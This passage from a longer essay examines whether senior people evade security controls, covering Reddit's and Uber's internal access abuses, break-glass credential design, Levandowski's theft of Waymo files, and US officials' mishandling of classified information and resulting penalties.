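Huffman admitted the edits within days. "I abused my power to give the bullies a hard time," he said in a phone interview in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Reddit's CEO regrets trolling Trump supporters by secretly editing their posts*. The edits broke Reddit's policies for employees, but those policies evidently didn't stop him from reaching the comments. He apologised, promised not to do it again, and said the company's community team was "pretty pissed" at him. Their anger may have deterred him, but only if he cared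 about it. It is unclear whether Reddit also removed his ability to make such edits.

The harm was small compared with Quadriga's, but the case is useful because Huffman had no money at stake and no elaborate plan. He had the access and was angry after a bad week, and he says he meant it as a joke.

### Uber's "God View"

Uber had an internal tool called "God View" that showed employees where individual riders were in real time. It became notorious in November 2014. The press reported that an executive had suggested hiring researchers to look into the private lives of critical journalists, and an article the next day described the tool. An Uber manager had used it to track a reporter, according to Business Insider's *Uber agrees to outside audits of its privacy program*.

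Uber responded publicly that it had a strict policy "prohibiting all employees at every level" from looking at riders' or drivers' data, except for a limited set of legitimate business purposes. It also said that specialists were continuously monitoring access. Read literally, the policy applied to Uber's chief executive too.

The FTC alleges that Uber built an automated monitoring system that December without the design or staff to cover its thousands of workers, and stopped using it around August 2015. For about the first six months of developing a replacement, Uber monitored access only to the accounts of "internal high-profile users, such as Uber executives", unless an employee reported a colleague. This monitoring helped protect executives from curious staff, but it didn't cover executives looking up ordinary riders.

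This is weak evidence that executives had a special exemption, because nearly everyone else's snooping went unwatched too. It does show that the privacy of celebrities and bosses came first when monitoring was scarce. There may have been an innocent reason for that, since they attract more snooping than strangers do.

Uber settled and agreed to 20 years of outside audits, so no court ruled on the allegations. During the investigation, intruders had again broken into Uber's stored data. Uber paid them $100,000 in late 2016 but did not tell the affected customers or the FTC for a year. A weakness of outside supervision is that the company still controls much of what the supervisor learns.

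### How break-glass access should work

A founder sometimes has a good reason to use the master credential. For example, the vet-booking company's login system might fail on a Saturday night, leaving every administrator locked out. Microsoft publishes detailed guidance on emergency accounts for Entra ID, its login management service. The table combines Microsoft's advice with the other usual elements of break-glass access and shows how well each step works when the person using the account runs the company.

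| Step | How it should work | When the founder uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed credential | A safe holds it, and it belongs to no individual | Works if she has no private copy |
| Stated reason | The user records what the emergency is | Works, but staff may accept a thin reason |
| Immediate alert | Every sign-in sends a message to other administrators | Works if she can't switch it off first |
| Time limit | Access ends when the emergency does | Weak if a subordinate has to ask for it back |
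| Review | A team checks the reason against the logs | Fails if the team answers to her |

Microsoft tells customers to give emergency accounts permanent administrator powers and to exclude them from login rules that might block them. This written exemption is sensible because nobody can satisfy a rule that requires a working phone when the phone network is down. But the software won't end permanent access, so somebody has to enforce the time limit by replacing the credential after the emergency and sealing the new one.

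Rank does the most harm during the review. Microsoft wants reviewers to establish whether the sign-in was a drill, a real emergency or misuse, and then to read the logs to see what the person did. This is routine when the person is an engineer. But if the founder used the account to copy the customer database, the reviewers must decide whether to record misuse by the person who sets their pay. They could write "emergency" and nobody would question it. The company would then have an accurate record of what happened but take no action, even if every earlier step had worked.

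An easy fix is to send the alert and the logs to a director as well. The director only needs to ask the founder what the emergency was and ask an engineer whether the answer is true, which doesn't require an understanding of cloud computing. To prevent the copying, the company has to make sure that the founder can't open the safe alone.

### Locking the company out

The best argument for letting a founder keep the credential is that the company might otherwise be unable to recover from a disaster. A small organisation with one or two administrators can lose all of them at once, which is why Tiffiany (2026), in *Don’t Get Locked Out*, urges charities to set up emergency accounts.

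Security measures can themselves cause a lockout. Microsoft describes a case in which every administrator needs approval to activate their powers, but no approver is active to give it. AWS warns customers not to keep the root password in a tool that runs on the same account, since they would need the password to reach it. According to AWS's *SEC01-BP02 Secure account root user and properties*, registering more than one second-factor device, which AWS recommends as a backup, disables the usual recovery process for a lost device.

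These dangers are a reason to have several custodians. A founder who holds the only key is a poor safeguard against them because she can fall ill, lose her phone or quarrel with the board. For a rough comparison, suppose that each person is unreachable 5% of the time, independently of everyone else.

- If the founder alone holds the credential, the company is locked out 5% of the time.
- If two people each hold half and both must be present, it is locked out 1 − 0.95² of the time, or almost 10%. The objection is right about this arrangement.
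- If three people can supply the password and three others the second factor, as in AWS's two-group design, a lockout requires all three members of a group to be missing. The chance is 0.05³ for each group, so about 0.025% in total, or one time in 4,000.

Real absences are not independent, because a company retreat or a phone outage can affect everyone at once. That is why Microsoft recommends at least two emergency accounts, credentials stored in separate fireproof safes, and a drill at least every 90 days. Still, the two groups are far more likely to be available than a lone founder, and no one person can sign in alone. Cryptocurrency wallets can work similarly, for example by requiring any three of five holders to sign a transfer. Cotten told a correspondent in 2018 that Quadriga used offline multi-signature wallets, but Ontario Securities Commission staff found that this was untrue.

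Splitting the credential limits a founder only if the other holders can refuse her. In the vet-booking company, all six custodians are employees, so she could still order one from each group to sign in, though two people would then know about it. Giving one part to somebody she can't dismiss, such as an outside director or a law firm, makes a refusal more credible but slows the response outside working hours.

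The founder also need not be a custodian of the root account. TheServerSide's *Top 5 AWS root account best practices* tells companies not to share the account with the chief executive, and AWS recommends limiting it to people with a strict business need, which few chief executives of a 500-person company have. But the rule would also have to cover her ordinary administrator account, the recovery phone number and the domain, or she could still reach the customer database without the root password.

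## Anthony Levandowski and the Waymo files

Anthony Levandowski ran the team that designed laser sensors for Google's self-driving cars. In December 2015 he copied about 14,000 of the project's files, and the next month he left to start a company that Uber soon bought. Any engineer on the project could request the kind of login he used, so he didn't need a master credential. Unlike Twitter, which lacked reliable logs of who had used its live systems, Google had detailed records of the copying. It found them about ten months later, after becoming suspicious for other reasons.

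Levandowski joined Google in 2007 and was a founding member of Project Chauffeur, the self-driving project that became a separate company, Waymo, in December 2016. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2019), he was in charge of the project's LiDAR engineering by the time he resigned. LiDAR sensors measure distance by bouncing laser pulses off nearby objects.

### The download

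Project Chauffeur kept its circuit board designs on a password-protected server called SVN. On 3 December 2015 Levandowski searched Google's internal network for instructions on logging in to it. On 11 December he installed the necessary software on his work laptop and downloaded the files. Three days later he connected a portable storage device to the laptop for about eight hours, and on 18 December he wiped the laptop by installing a new operating system.

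Judge William Alsup, who heard Waymo's lawsuit against Uber, described these events in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiff's Motion* (2017). The ruling was preliminary, but he called the evidence of the download "compelling", and Uber did not deny that Levandowski had taken the files.

Levandowski was negotiating with Uber at the time. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States' Sentencing Memo* (2020), he met Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, on 20 December and uploaded LiDAR files to his personal Dropbox account the next day. On 4 January 2016 he downloaded about five more files and met Uber executives again. He formed his company, Ottomotto (usually called Otto), on 15 January and resigned from Google without notice on 27 January. Uber bought Otto for about $680 million that August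 and put him in charge of its self-driving cars.

Waymo sued in February 2017. The main figures changed little between Waymo's *Complaint* (2017) and Levandowski's plea agreement three years later.

| Document | Main download | Where the files went | Files from Google Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, complaint, 2017 | Over 14,000 files (9.7 GB), 11 December | A storage device, 14 December | At least five presentations |
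| US District Court for the Northern District of California, order, 2017 | Over 14,000 files (9.7 GB), 11 December | A storage device, 14 December | Six documents |
| US Department of Justice, indictment, 2019 | About 14,000 files, 11 December | His personal laptop, 14 December | At least 20 files |
| US Department of Justice, on the plea agreement, 2020 | About 14,000 files, 11 December | His personal laptop, 14 December | Several, including the one he admitted stealing |

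Google could tell from its records that he had connected a storage device to a company laptop, but it couldn't trace the files onto a computer he owned. Waymo still did not know in 2017 how he had used them, partly because he invoked his constitutional right not to incriminate himself. Harris reports in *Waymo vs. Uber* that he did so more than 400 times in one day of questioning.

### Ten months before anyone found it

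Gary Brown, a forensic security engineer at Google, found the downloads around October 2016. He could tell from the company's logs when Levandowski had installed the software and how long he had connected the storage device. According to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Requests That Federal Judge Block Uber From Operating Its Self-Driving Tech* (2017), Brown said in a sworn statement that the download was easy to track because Levandowski had used a company laptop.

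Brown began his search because of Waymo's lawyers, not an alert. Employees had been leaving abruptly to join Levandowski, and in July 2016 John Krafcik, who ran the self-driving project, emailed the head of human resources: "two people to Otto...need a plan". *Order re* (Corley, 2017), a ruling by the magistrate judge who handled disputes over evidence, confirms that the lawyers initiated the forensic investigation. Brown testified that one of them, Tom Gorman, suspected the download and told him to look for evidence of it, according to Courthouse News' *Subpoenas Quashed in Waymo v. Uber Driverless Car War*. Brown found evidence of the download in the network traffic.

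On 13 December 2016 a supplier accidentally copied a Waymo employee on an email with drawings of an Otto circuit board. This strengthened Waymo's suspicion that Uber was using its designs, but Brown had already found the downloads.

It is harder to prove that nobody had checked the logs earlier. At the trial in February 2018, Uber's lawyer suggested to Sasha Zbrozek, the engineer who had designed the server, that he did not know whether anyone monitored logins or downloads. "No," Zbrozek replied, according to Courthouse News, "but nobody monitors when you get water from the fridge either." Someone else at Google could have been monitoring the server without his knowledge. But Waymo had to prove that it had made reasonable efforts to keep the files secret, so it had a strong incentive to mention any alert or earlier review.

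Waymo's *First Amended Complaint* (2017) describes "stringent security measures", including encryption, two-step login, restricted access, cameras and guards. These mostly keep out unauthorised people. Google also regularly audited who was authorised to use the server, but Levandowski would have passed that check because he had a valid login. Google seems not to have reviewed what authorised people did with their access.

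A simple alert for large downloads would not have helped much. According to Uber's lawyer, the server copied its entire contents to an employee's computer at each login. Zbrozek had told Waymo's lawyers in 2016 that hardware engineers "all do full checkouts", meaning they routinely copied everything. Staff would soon have learned to ignore an alert that went off each time. A better alert would have combined several signs, such as that a manager who did no circuit design had downloaded everything once, connected a storage device for eight hours and wiped the laptop within a week. Google had the data to connect these events, but doing so takes more work than counting files.

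Routine review also burdens honest staff. Zbrozek complained that the investigation had "a chilling effect on being a hardware engineer", because it made ordinary work look suspicious.

An alert on 11 December would have given Google 47 days to question Levandowski while he was still an employee. By October he had been gone for eight months, and some evidence may no longer have existed. *Summary Report Project Unicorn Investigation* (2016), which the forensics firm Stroz Friedberg wrote for lawyers acting for Uber and Otto, describes interviews in March 2016 in which he said he had found Google source code and design files on five disks at home and had destroyed the disks at a commercial shredding facility. Stroz Friedberg gave Uber's outside lawyers a redacted account of the interview in April, so they learned months before Google did that he had kept its files.

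### What his seniority contributed

Levandowski did not need his rank to get into the server. Project employees got a username and password by emailing the administrator, and the engineers who designed circuit boards had a better reason to ask than he did. Under the principle of least privilege, a manager who did no detailed design work might not have had access. But refusing Levandowski would have been awkward, because he headed the LiDAR team and could easily have said he wanted to see his engineers' progress.

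Levandowski's rank did help make the download look innocent. In September 2016 Gorman, the lawyer, found it suspicious that Levandowski had used the server only once and had copied everything, and asked Zbrozek, the engineer, about it. Zbrozek replied that Levandowski was "a high-level manager" who might have been checking on progress or dreaming of doing some engineering himself. "Doesn't ring the alarm bells for me," he wrote, according to emails reported by Gizmodo.

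But Zbrozek had other reasons to be relaxed. He wrote that the files were so "low-value" that his team had thought about storing them outside Google, and that the project had historically valued its software much more than its hardware. Waymo pointed out that he wrote this before the company knew Levandowski had tried to hide the download. At the trial he testified that the server clearly held "a lot of value", though by then his employer's case partly depended on that claim. Because he had several reasons not to worry, his emails can't show how much rank mattered.

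There were also earlier warnings about Levandowski. Waymo's lawyer indicated while questioning him that Google had worried about conflicts of interest when it learned of his side companies. In 2013 a supplier told Google that a firm called Odin Wave had ordered a part resembling one of Google's. Prosecutors later alleged that Levandowski had helped form Odin Wave in 2012 without telling Google. In summer 2015 he told a colleague, Pierre-Yves Droz, that Uber would be interested in buying the LiDAR team.

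Google nevertheless left him in charge of LiDAR until he resigned. It may have been reluctant to confront a star engineer whom a competitor would hire. Or it may have investigated and found too little to act on, since Levandowski refused to answer a lawyer's questions and the questions themselves were not evidence. The court papers do not show which explanation is right.

### Whether Google would have caught an ordinary engineer sooner

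The nearest comparison is with two less senior employees who left for Otto in July 2016. Sameer Kshirsagar, a manager who dealt with suppliers, exported five documents from Google Drive in June and July, and Radu Raduta, a manufacturing engineer, exported three in July. Brown found their downloads in the same investigation as Levandowski's. Kshirsagar said in a sworn statement that he had exported the documents for his job and taken no copies with him.

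The interval was shorter for these two only because they had downloaded their files later. Nothing indicates that Google noticed their exports at the time either, although a handful of files is harder to spot than 14,000. Together with Zbrozek's evidence about routine full downloads, this suggests that Google would also have missed an ordinary engineer copying the whole server. Two cases can't establish that, and the court record doesn't cover how Google handled other departing engineers.

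Levandowski's prominence may even have made Waymo more likely to discover the copying. Waymo investigated because more than a dozen engineers had followed him to a competitor that had paid $680 million for his company. If an unknown engineer had copied the same files and moved to a small startup, Waymo's lawyers might never have requested an investigation.

### One admission out of 33 charges

The companies settled in early 2018, during the trial, as BuzzFeed News' *A Former Uber Executive Was Charged With Stealing Google's Self-Driving Car Secrets* recounts. The jury therefore never decided whether Uber had used stolen secrets. Uber gave Waymo's side shares worth about $245 million and promised not to use the technology. It had fired Levandowski in 2017. Uber said that he took the files to secure a $120 million bonus he expected from Google, and that it had not wanted them, according to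 Fortune's *Uber Says It Never Told Levandowski to Take Waymo's Files* (2017).

A grand jury indicted Levandowski in August 2019 on 33 counts of stealing or attempting to steal trade secrets. Each count concerned one file. Twenty-six of the files came from the SVN server and seven from Google Drive. He pleaded guilty to the last count, which concerned a weekly tracking document from Google Drive that listed each team's technical goals. He admitted that the document was a trade secret, that he had meant to use it to benefit himself and Uber, and that he had opened it after resigning. Prosecutors dropped the other 32 counts.

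The one file Levandowski was convicted of stealing was therefore not among the 14,000. He admitted downloading thousands of project files, but he did not admit that the circuit board designs among them were trade secrets, and no court made a final ruling on that question. Alsup's 2017 order found only that the files likely contained some trade secrets. The tracking document may also be better evidence about seniority than the circuit board designs, because a summary of every team's goals is useful mainly to managers.

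Fortune (2020) reported that Levandowski's lawyers argued the sentence should reflect only the one count. They asked for 12 months of home confinement, while prosecutors wanted 27 months in prison. On 4 August 2020 Alsup sentenced him to 18 months in prison and ordered him to pay a $95,000 fine and $756,499 in restitution to Waymo. The US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail* quotes Alsup calling the theft "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen", although the plea agreement had estimated the loss at up to $1.5 million.

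Alsup's main reason for choosing prison was deterrence. He said a lighter sentence would give "a green light to every future brilliant engineer to steal trade secrets", and compared the stolen material to a competitor's game plan. SiliconANGLE (2020) also quotes his view that with billions at stake, "good people will do terrible things". Courthouse News reports that the prosecutor, Katherine Wawrzyniak, emphasised Levandowski's "elite status" and told the court that there should not be "two systems of justice", one of them for the well-to-do.

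Alsup let Levandowski delay prison until the Covid-19 pandemic eased. President Trump fully pardoned him on 20 January 2021, before he had served any of the sentence. Levandowski's supporters included the investor Peter Thiel, according to Engadget's *Donald Trump pardons ex-Waymo, Uber engineer Anthony Levandowski*. An unknown engineer would probably have struggled to find that kind of support. Levandowski did face financial consequences, because a court had ordered him to pay Google $179 million in a separate contract dispute. The order led him to file for bankruptcy, according to The Robot Report.

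### Lo Wei-jen and TSMC

A more recent dispute involves a more senior executive, with much less evidence of copying. Lo Wei-jen joined TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, as a vice president in 2004. According to *TSMC sues ex-SVP for allegedly taking secrets to Intel* (Chen, 2025), he became a senior vice president in 2014, retired on 27 July 2025 and almost immediately joined Intel, a competitor, as an executive vice president.

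TSMC sued him in Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court on 25 November 2025. It alleged that he had broken a non-compete agreement and that there was a high probability he would pass trade secrets to Intel, or already had. TechNode (2025) reports a further allegation that before retiring he accessed sensitive information on two advanced manufacturing processes, 2-nanometre and A14. Intel denied the accusations and said it had strict controls on intellectual property. Taiwan's economy ministry opened its own inquiry. The reports date from the week of the filing, before any court had tested TSMC's claims, and do not cover how the case stood in late 2026.

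TSMC's allegations involve meetings as well as files. According to Parameter, the company says that after Lo moved to a different department in March 2024, he met research staff to learn about technology still in development. If so, seniority probably mattered more than it did for Levandowski. Researchers would be unlikely to refuse to brief a senior vice president, but they might ask a junior engineer from another department why he wanted to know.

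A calendar may show that a meeting took place, but evidence of what Lo asked depends on the memories of the people in the room, and no log can show what he remembered when he left. Nobody could memorize 14,000 circuit files or an AI model's weights, so stealing those still requires making a copy, which a system can record.

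## Senior US officials and classified information

The US government guards its secrets far more strictly than Google guarded its circuit boards. It classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much damage disclosure could do. The most sensitive material also has a code word, and even people with a Top Secret clearance need separate permission to read it. Anyone who reads classified information needs a clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a work-related reason. They must keep documents in an approved safe or secure room, or on computer networks separate from the internet.

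Classified information is a hard test of whether rank exempts anyone from security controls. Everyone with a clearance has to take training, so few officials can plausibly say they didn't know the rules, and some breaches are crimes. Wilfully keeping national defence information without authority is a felony under the Espionage Act, punishable by up to ten years in prison. Knowingly removing classified documents to an unauthorised place is a lesser offence. Just Security's *Lessons from Petraeus’s Guilty Plea for Trump’s Classified Docs Investigation* explains that the maximum sentence for this offence was one year until Congress raised it to five in 2018.

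### John Deutch's home computers

John Deutch was Director of Central Intelligence, the head of the CIA, from May 1995 to December 1996. The CIA Inspector General's *Improper Handling of Classified Information by John M. Deutch* (2000) describes his breach and the agency's response. Technicians gave him separate, color-coded computers for classified and unclassified work. At home he had only unclassified computers, which were connected to the internet by modem.

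While he was CIA director, John Deutch wrote classified documents on computers designated for unclassified use. Specialists later recovered 42 complete documents and 32 fragments, some of them Top Secret. Family members had also used the computer at his Maryland home, and one had used it to connect to a university library. The specialists found no clear evidence that anyone had stolen the files, but they couldn't rule it out.

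Deutch called his use of unclassified computers for sensitive documents a bad habit, and the Department of Defense Inspector General found that he had done the same in his previous jobs at the Pentagon. But he told the CIA's investigators that he had deliberately written his most sensitive documents on the unclassified machines, because CIA officials might get into the classified network at night and read them.

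The CIA found classified files on computers at John Deutch's house on 17 December 1996, three days after his last day as director. The discovery did not come from a routine check. Deutch wanted to keep his government computers after leaving office, so the agency sent an information security officer and an engineer to his house to make an inventory, and they found the files.

Security staff would normally have seized the equipment immediately. Instead, an administrator consulted the general counsel, Michael O'Neil, and told the officer to copy the suspect files and leave. Deutch kept four storage cards for six more days. He said he went through them to delete personal information, and he paged the engineer when he could not delete files from one card. Specialists later found that one card had 1,083 erased items and that another had been reformatted.

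O'Neil then kept the four cards in his safe until February. Deutch had appointed both him and Nora Slatkin, the executive director, and they helped oversee the security inquiry. The investigators never interviewed Deutch. A security lawyer complained in an email that the investigation had been "one in name only". Slatkin denied interfering, and O'Neil denied refusing to hand over the cards. The CIA Inspector General concluded that their actions had the effect of delaying a prompt and thorough investigation, which is a milder finding than deliberate obstruction.

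In a very similar case from the same period, the agency found in November 1996 that another senior official had written Top Secret documents on a home computer and an unclassified laptop, and had used both to visit internet sites.

| | The other official | Deutch |
|---|---|---|
| Report to the Justice Department | Within about a month | After 15 months |
| Discipline | Demotion, a two-year reprimand and 30 working days' suspension without pay | None |
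| Access afterwards | Not stated | Consulting contract renewed twice, with a Top Secret clearance |

Deutch's case differed from the other official's in that he had a safe at home and permission to take classified material there, and as a former employee he could not be demoted. But the security lawyer said that the CIA would typically bar a former employee in his position from holding a clearance. The CIA Inspector General found that the agency had not held Deutch to its usual standards for access to classified information. Since the other official was also senior, the CIA seems not to have enforced its rules against Deutch because he had been its director.

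The delay also meant that Deutch was no longer covered by a law, then in force, that provided for an independent prosecutor in cases against certain top officials. The law covered a CIA director for only one year after he left office, and that year had passed by the time the Justice Department heard about Deutch.

The department declined to prosecute in April 1999, and the CIA suspended Deutch's clearances that August (CIA, 1999). The agency's spokesman knew of no precedent for the suspension, according to CBS News' *CIA Pulls Deutch's Clearance*. The CIA also reprimanded or admonished six officials over the affair but said that nobody had intentionally impeded the investigation, according to a report reposted by the mailing list Information Security News. Prosecutors reviewed the case again in 2000 and seemed to favour a misdemeanour charge, the Los Angeles Times (2000) reported. Deutch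 agreed to plead guilty to a misdemeanour in January 2001, but President Clinton pardoned him before prosecutors could file the charge.

### David Petraeus's notebooks

General David Petraeus commanded US and allied forces in Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011, then became director of the CIA. The eight notebooks he filled in Afghanistan included covert officers' identities, war strategy and his discussions with the president. A Defense Department historian collected his other papers for secure storage, but Petraeus kept the notebooks.

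In August 2011 David Petraeus left notebooks containing classified information for several days at a house in Washington for Paula Broadwell, his biographer, with whom he was having an affair. She had a security clearance, but it did not cover this material. According to Verdict's *Petraeus’s Legal Problems Could Have Been Much Worse* (2015), she had recorded him calling some of the notebooks "highly classified", which shows that he knew what he was giving her. None of the classified information appeared in her book.

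When Petraeus resigned from the CIA in November 2012, he signed a form certifying that he had no classified material, although the notebooks were still in his house. The CIA apparently took his word for it. The FBI learned of the affair only because another woman complained about harassing emails, which agents traced to Broadwell. The FBI seized the notebooks in April 2013.

Petraeus had also told FBI agents that he never gave Broadwell classified information. The Justice Department's *Acting US Attorney Jill Westmoreland Rose Statement* says he admitted lying to the FBI and the CIA. Lying to the FBI is a felony with a maximum of five years in prison, but prosecutors did not charge him with it. In 2015 he pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of removing classified material, then a misdemeanour. The judge gave him two years' probation and raised the agreed fine from $40,000 to $100,000. Just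 Security notes that some FBI agents were reportedly upset by the deal and feared it would make prison sentences harder to win in later leak cases.

### Hillary Clinton's server

As secretary of state from 2009 to 2013, Hillary Clinton used a private server at her home for official email. The State Department's inspector general found in 2016 that she had not asked the department's security officials to approve this, and that they would have refused. Many people knew about the private address because they exchanged emails with her.

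In July 2016, FBI director James Comey announced that 110 emails from Hillary Clinton's private server contained information that was classified at the time. They belonged to 52 chains, eight of which contained Top Secret information. Very few of the 110 emails had any classification marking. The State Department's ordinary email was not allowed to carry classified information either, so using it would not have made these messages lawful.

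Comey called Clinton and her aides "extremely careless" but recommended no charges. He said earlier prosecutions had involved some combination of intentional mishandling, vast quantities of material, disloyalty and obstruction. He added that conduct like Clinton's often led to security or administrative sanctions. Clinton, like Deutch before her, was no longer subject to most of those sanctions because she had already left government.

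The Justice Department's inspector general criticised Comey's public handling of the Clinton email case in 2018, but found no evidence that political bias determined the prosecutors' decision not to charge her. A State Department review in 2019 held 38 people responsible for 91 security violations connected with her emails, but found no persuasive evidence of systemic, deliberate mishandling of classified information.

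### The Trump and Biden documents

Donald Trump took boxes of papers to Mar-a-Lago, his Florida home and club, when he left the White House in January 2021. After a subpoena in May 2022, his representatives handed over 38 documents with classification markings and certified that they had searched diligently. The FBI searched the property that August and found more than 100 others.

A grand jury indicted Donald Trump in June 2023, mainly for wilfully keeping national defence information. It also alleged that he had an aide move boxes of documents so that his own lawyer would not find them. Trump pleaded not guilty. Judge Aileen Cannon dismissed the case in July 2024, ruling that the special counsel, Jack Smith, had been unlawfully appointed. The Justice Department dropped its appeal against Trump after he won that year's election, because its policy forbids prosecuting a sitting president.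 The case never went to trial, so the account of the boxes remains an allegation.

Joe Biden's lawyers found classified documents from his vice presidency in a Washington office in November 2022 and reported them. Investigators found more at his home in Delaware, some in the garage. He had also kept notebooks and read classified passages from them to his ghostwriter. In a 2017 recording, he told the ghostwriter he had "just found all the classified stuff downstairs".

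Special counsel Robert Hur reported in February 2024 that there was evidence Joe Biden had wilfully retained classified documents, but not enough to prove it beyond a reasonable doubt. Hur thought jurors might believe that Biden had forgotten the documents, or had thought the notebooks were his to keep. He noted that Ronald Reagan had taken home diaries containing classified information, and that the Justice Department knew this and did not act. He also noted that Biden had let investigators search his homes, whereas Trump was accused of obstructing them.

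In both cases the control failed when the official left office. A president's staff pack the boxes, and nobody with authority over the president inspects them.

### Pete Hegseth's Signal messages

In March 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, posted details of imminent air strikes in Yemen, including launch times and types of aircraft, to a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app. The national security adviser, Mike Waltz, had added the editor of The Atlantic to the group by mistake. The other members included the vice president and several cabinet members. In the messages that the magazine published, none of them objected to the use of Signal.

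The Pentagon's inspector general reported in December 2025 that the details Hegseth shared matched an email the military had marked Secret. Hegseth said he had shared only an unclassified summary. The inspector general accepted that he had the authority to declassify the details, but found that he had broken a separate rule against using a personal phone and an unapproved app for non-public military information. The inspector general also found that the messages had put the mission and its pilots at risk.

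Hegseth's legal power to declassify a launch time therefore addressed only one of the two complaints, because it didn't make a personal phone an approved way to send that information. The report recommended no punishment, and Hegseth called it a total exoneration.

### John Bolton's emails

John Bolton, national security adviser from 2018 to 2019, is the only one of these officials to be sentenced to prison. He used personal accounts to send his wife and daughter notes on his work, including Top Secret information. Investigators learned of the notes after hackers linked to Iran broke into his email, according to ABC News' *Ex-Trump adviser John Bolton sentenced to 6 months over classified docs* (2026). No government system seems to have detected that he was sending them.

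A grand jury indicted John Bolton, a former national security adviser to Trump, on 18 counts in October 2025. He pleaded guilty to one count of wilful retention in June 2026 and apologised in court (Diaz, 2026, *John Bolton, former Trump national security adviser, pleads guilty*). The deal cost him $2.25 million and his federal retirement benefits, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Prosecution of John Bolton over classified information*.

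On 4 December 2026, Judge Theodore Chuang sentenced John Bolton to six months in prison. Prosecutors had asked for five years and Bolton for probation, which Chuang called "insufficient", according to *Trump critic John Bolton gets six months behind bars* (Walker, 2026). Chuang counted Bolton's seniority and expertise against him. *Espionage Act Now An Even Bigger Political Weapon* (Gosztola, 2026) quotes Chuang as saying that powerful people could not have their own set of rules.

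Gosztola nevertheless considers the case retribution. Bolton had become a prominent critic of Trump, who has repeatedly urged the Justice Department to pursue his perceived enemies. The administration denies retaliating. Bolton admitted the offence, so the dispute is about why prosecutors chose him. His case shows that high office doesn't guarantee protection, but it is weak evidence of how prosecutors treat a senior official on good terms with the president.

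### Penalties by rank

The closest comparisons are with less senior people convicted of removing or keeping classified information, not of publishing it or giving it to a foreign power. The table also includes Sandy Berger, a former national security adviser who took documents from the National Archives.

| Person | Position | Material | Offence | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berger, 2005 | Former national security adviser | Five copies of a report | Removal | Probation, $50,000 fine |
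| Petraeus, 2015 | Former CIA director | Eight notebooks | Removal | Probation, $100,000 fine |
| Bryan Nishimura, 2015 | Navy reservist | Digital military files | Removal | Probation, $7,500 fine |
| Nghia Pho, 2018 | National Security Agency (NSA) developer | Large volume, over about five years | Wilful retention | 5½ years |
| Harold Martin, 2019 | NSA contractor | Up to 50 terabytes, over about 20 years | Wilful retention | 9 years |
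| Asia Lavarello, 2022 | Defense Department civilian | Several documents and notes | Removal | 3 months |
| Kendra Kingsbury, 2023 | FBI analyst | 386 documents | Wilful retention | 3 years 10 months |
| Bolton, 2026 | Former national security adviser | Over 1,000 pages of notes, partly classified | Wilful retention | 6 months |

The choice of charge matters more than anything else in the table. Nishimura held no high office, yet he got the same two years' probation as Petraeus for the same offence. Rank could still matter when prosecutors decide which offence to charge, and Petraeus is the clearest example. He knew the notebooks were classified, showed them to someone not allowed to read them, and lied to the FBI. Verdict points out that those facts could have supported several felony charges.

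Other factors explain much of the remaining gap. Martin filled his house, shed and car with material over two decades. Pho said he took work home to improve his performance reviews, but he removed some of the NSA's most sensitive hacking tools. Kingsbury had phone contact with people linked to terrorism investigations and declined to explain it. Petraeus pleaded guilty without an indictment, so the government did not have to discuss the notebooks at a trial.

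Bolton's sentence is harder to explain by the volume of material or the harm done. He committed the same offence as Kingsbury, and some of his notes reached a hostile state's hackers, but his sentence was about an eighth as long. He was 78, had pleaded guilty and had agreed to pay a large sum, all of which may have reduced his sentence. Four sentences for wilful retention are too few to separate the effects of these factors from the effect of rank.

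When sentencing Pho in 2018, the judge noted that Petraeus had not spent a day in prison and wondered aloud whether the powerful win over the powerless. The judge sat in the same Maryland federal court where Chuang later sentenced Bolton.

The strongest argument for the decisions not to charge Clinton and Biden is the need to prove intent. An analyst who takes hundreds of marked documents home can hardly claim to have done so by accident. A secretary of state receives thousands of emails from aides, and a vice president has staff to pack his boxes, so prosecutors must show what each personally knew. This legal distinction is fair, but in practice it favours people whose staff handle documents for them.

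Senior officials also face investigations on a scale that few analysts would. Hur's team interviewed 147 witnesses, and the FBI spent about a year on Clinton's emails. But these inquiries came after the breaches, and mostly after the official had left the job. They are evidence that prosecutors took the cases seriously, but not that anyone was able to enforce the rules at the time.

The table also omits everyone whose employer dealt with a breach internally. Junior staff who lose a clearance or a job rarely make the news, nor do senior officials who get a quiet warning from a colleague. A fair test would compare all known breaches at each rank, but no public data set allows that.

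### Correcting the boss

The Deutch case has the best record of what subordinates thought while dealing with a superior. The administrator who handled his request for the computers told him he had "strong reservations". Deutch slammed his desk drawer shut and thanked him without answering. Two CIA lawyers also objected to the loan, then gave way when O'Neil assured them Deutch would use the machines only for official work.

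One of those lawyers wrote a memo recording what had happened, sealed the only copy in an envelope and kept it, something he had never done before in his career. He expected an inspector general to investigate eventually, and judged it "unwise" to tell O'Neil, his boss, about the memo. He didn't think he could stop the loan, so he was preparing to defend himself later.

After the discovery, the official supervising the inquiry worried that the security staff would "get ground up". Another said that Slatkin and O'Neil had worn her down. The deputy general counsel reasoned that Deutch could waive the rules on handling secrets for himself because he had issued them. A security lawyer objected that some of the material belonged to a programme outside the CIA's control and that Deutch had no power to declassify it. The deputy's view prevailed, and the agency sent no report to the Justice Department.

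Two employees in the office that ran the State Department's computer support raised concerns about Hillary Clinton's private email in 2010, though at least one was worried about preserving records rather than protecting secrets. According to the department's inspector general, their director told one of them that lawyers had approved the system and told the other never to speak of it again. The inspector general found no evidence that lawyers had approved it.

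Staff at the National Archives deferred to Berger even though none of them reported to him. They let him read secret documents in a senior official's office instead of the secure reading room. When they began to suspect him in 2003, they secretly numbered the documents before his next visit. One went missing, so they gave him another copy, and he took that too. The numbering revealed what he had taken, but the staff did not confront him while he was in the building.

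Someone outside the chain of command can help, if that person hears about the problem and acts. The CIA's inspector general, Frederick Hitz, learned of the Deutch files the day after they were found, but left the matter to the security office. His staff took it up only in February 1998, when the head of the security inquiry mentioned it to one of them, wrongly assuming they were already investigating. They reported it to the Justice Department within six weeks.

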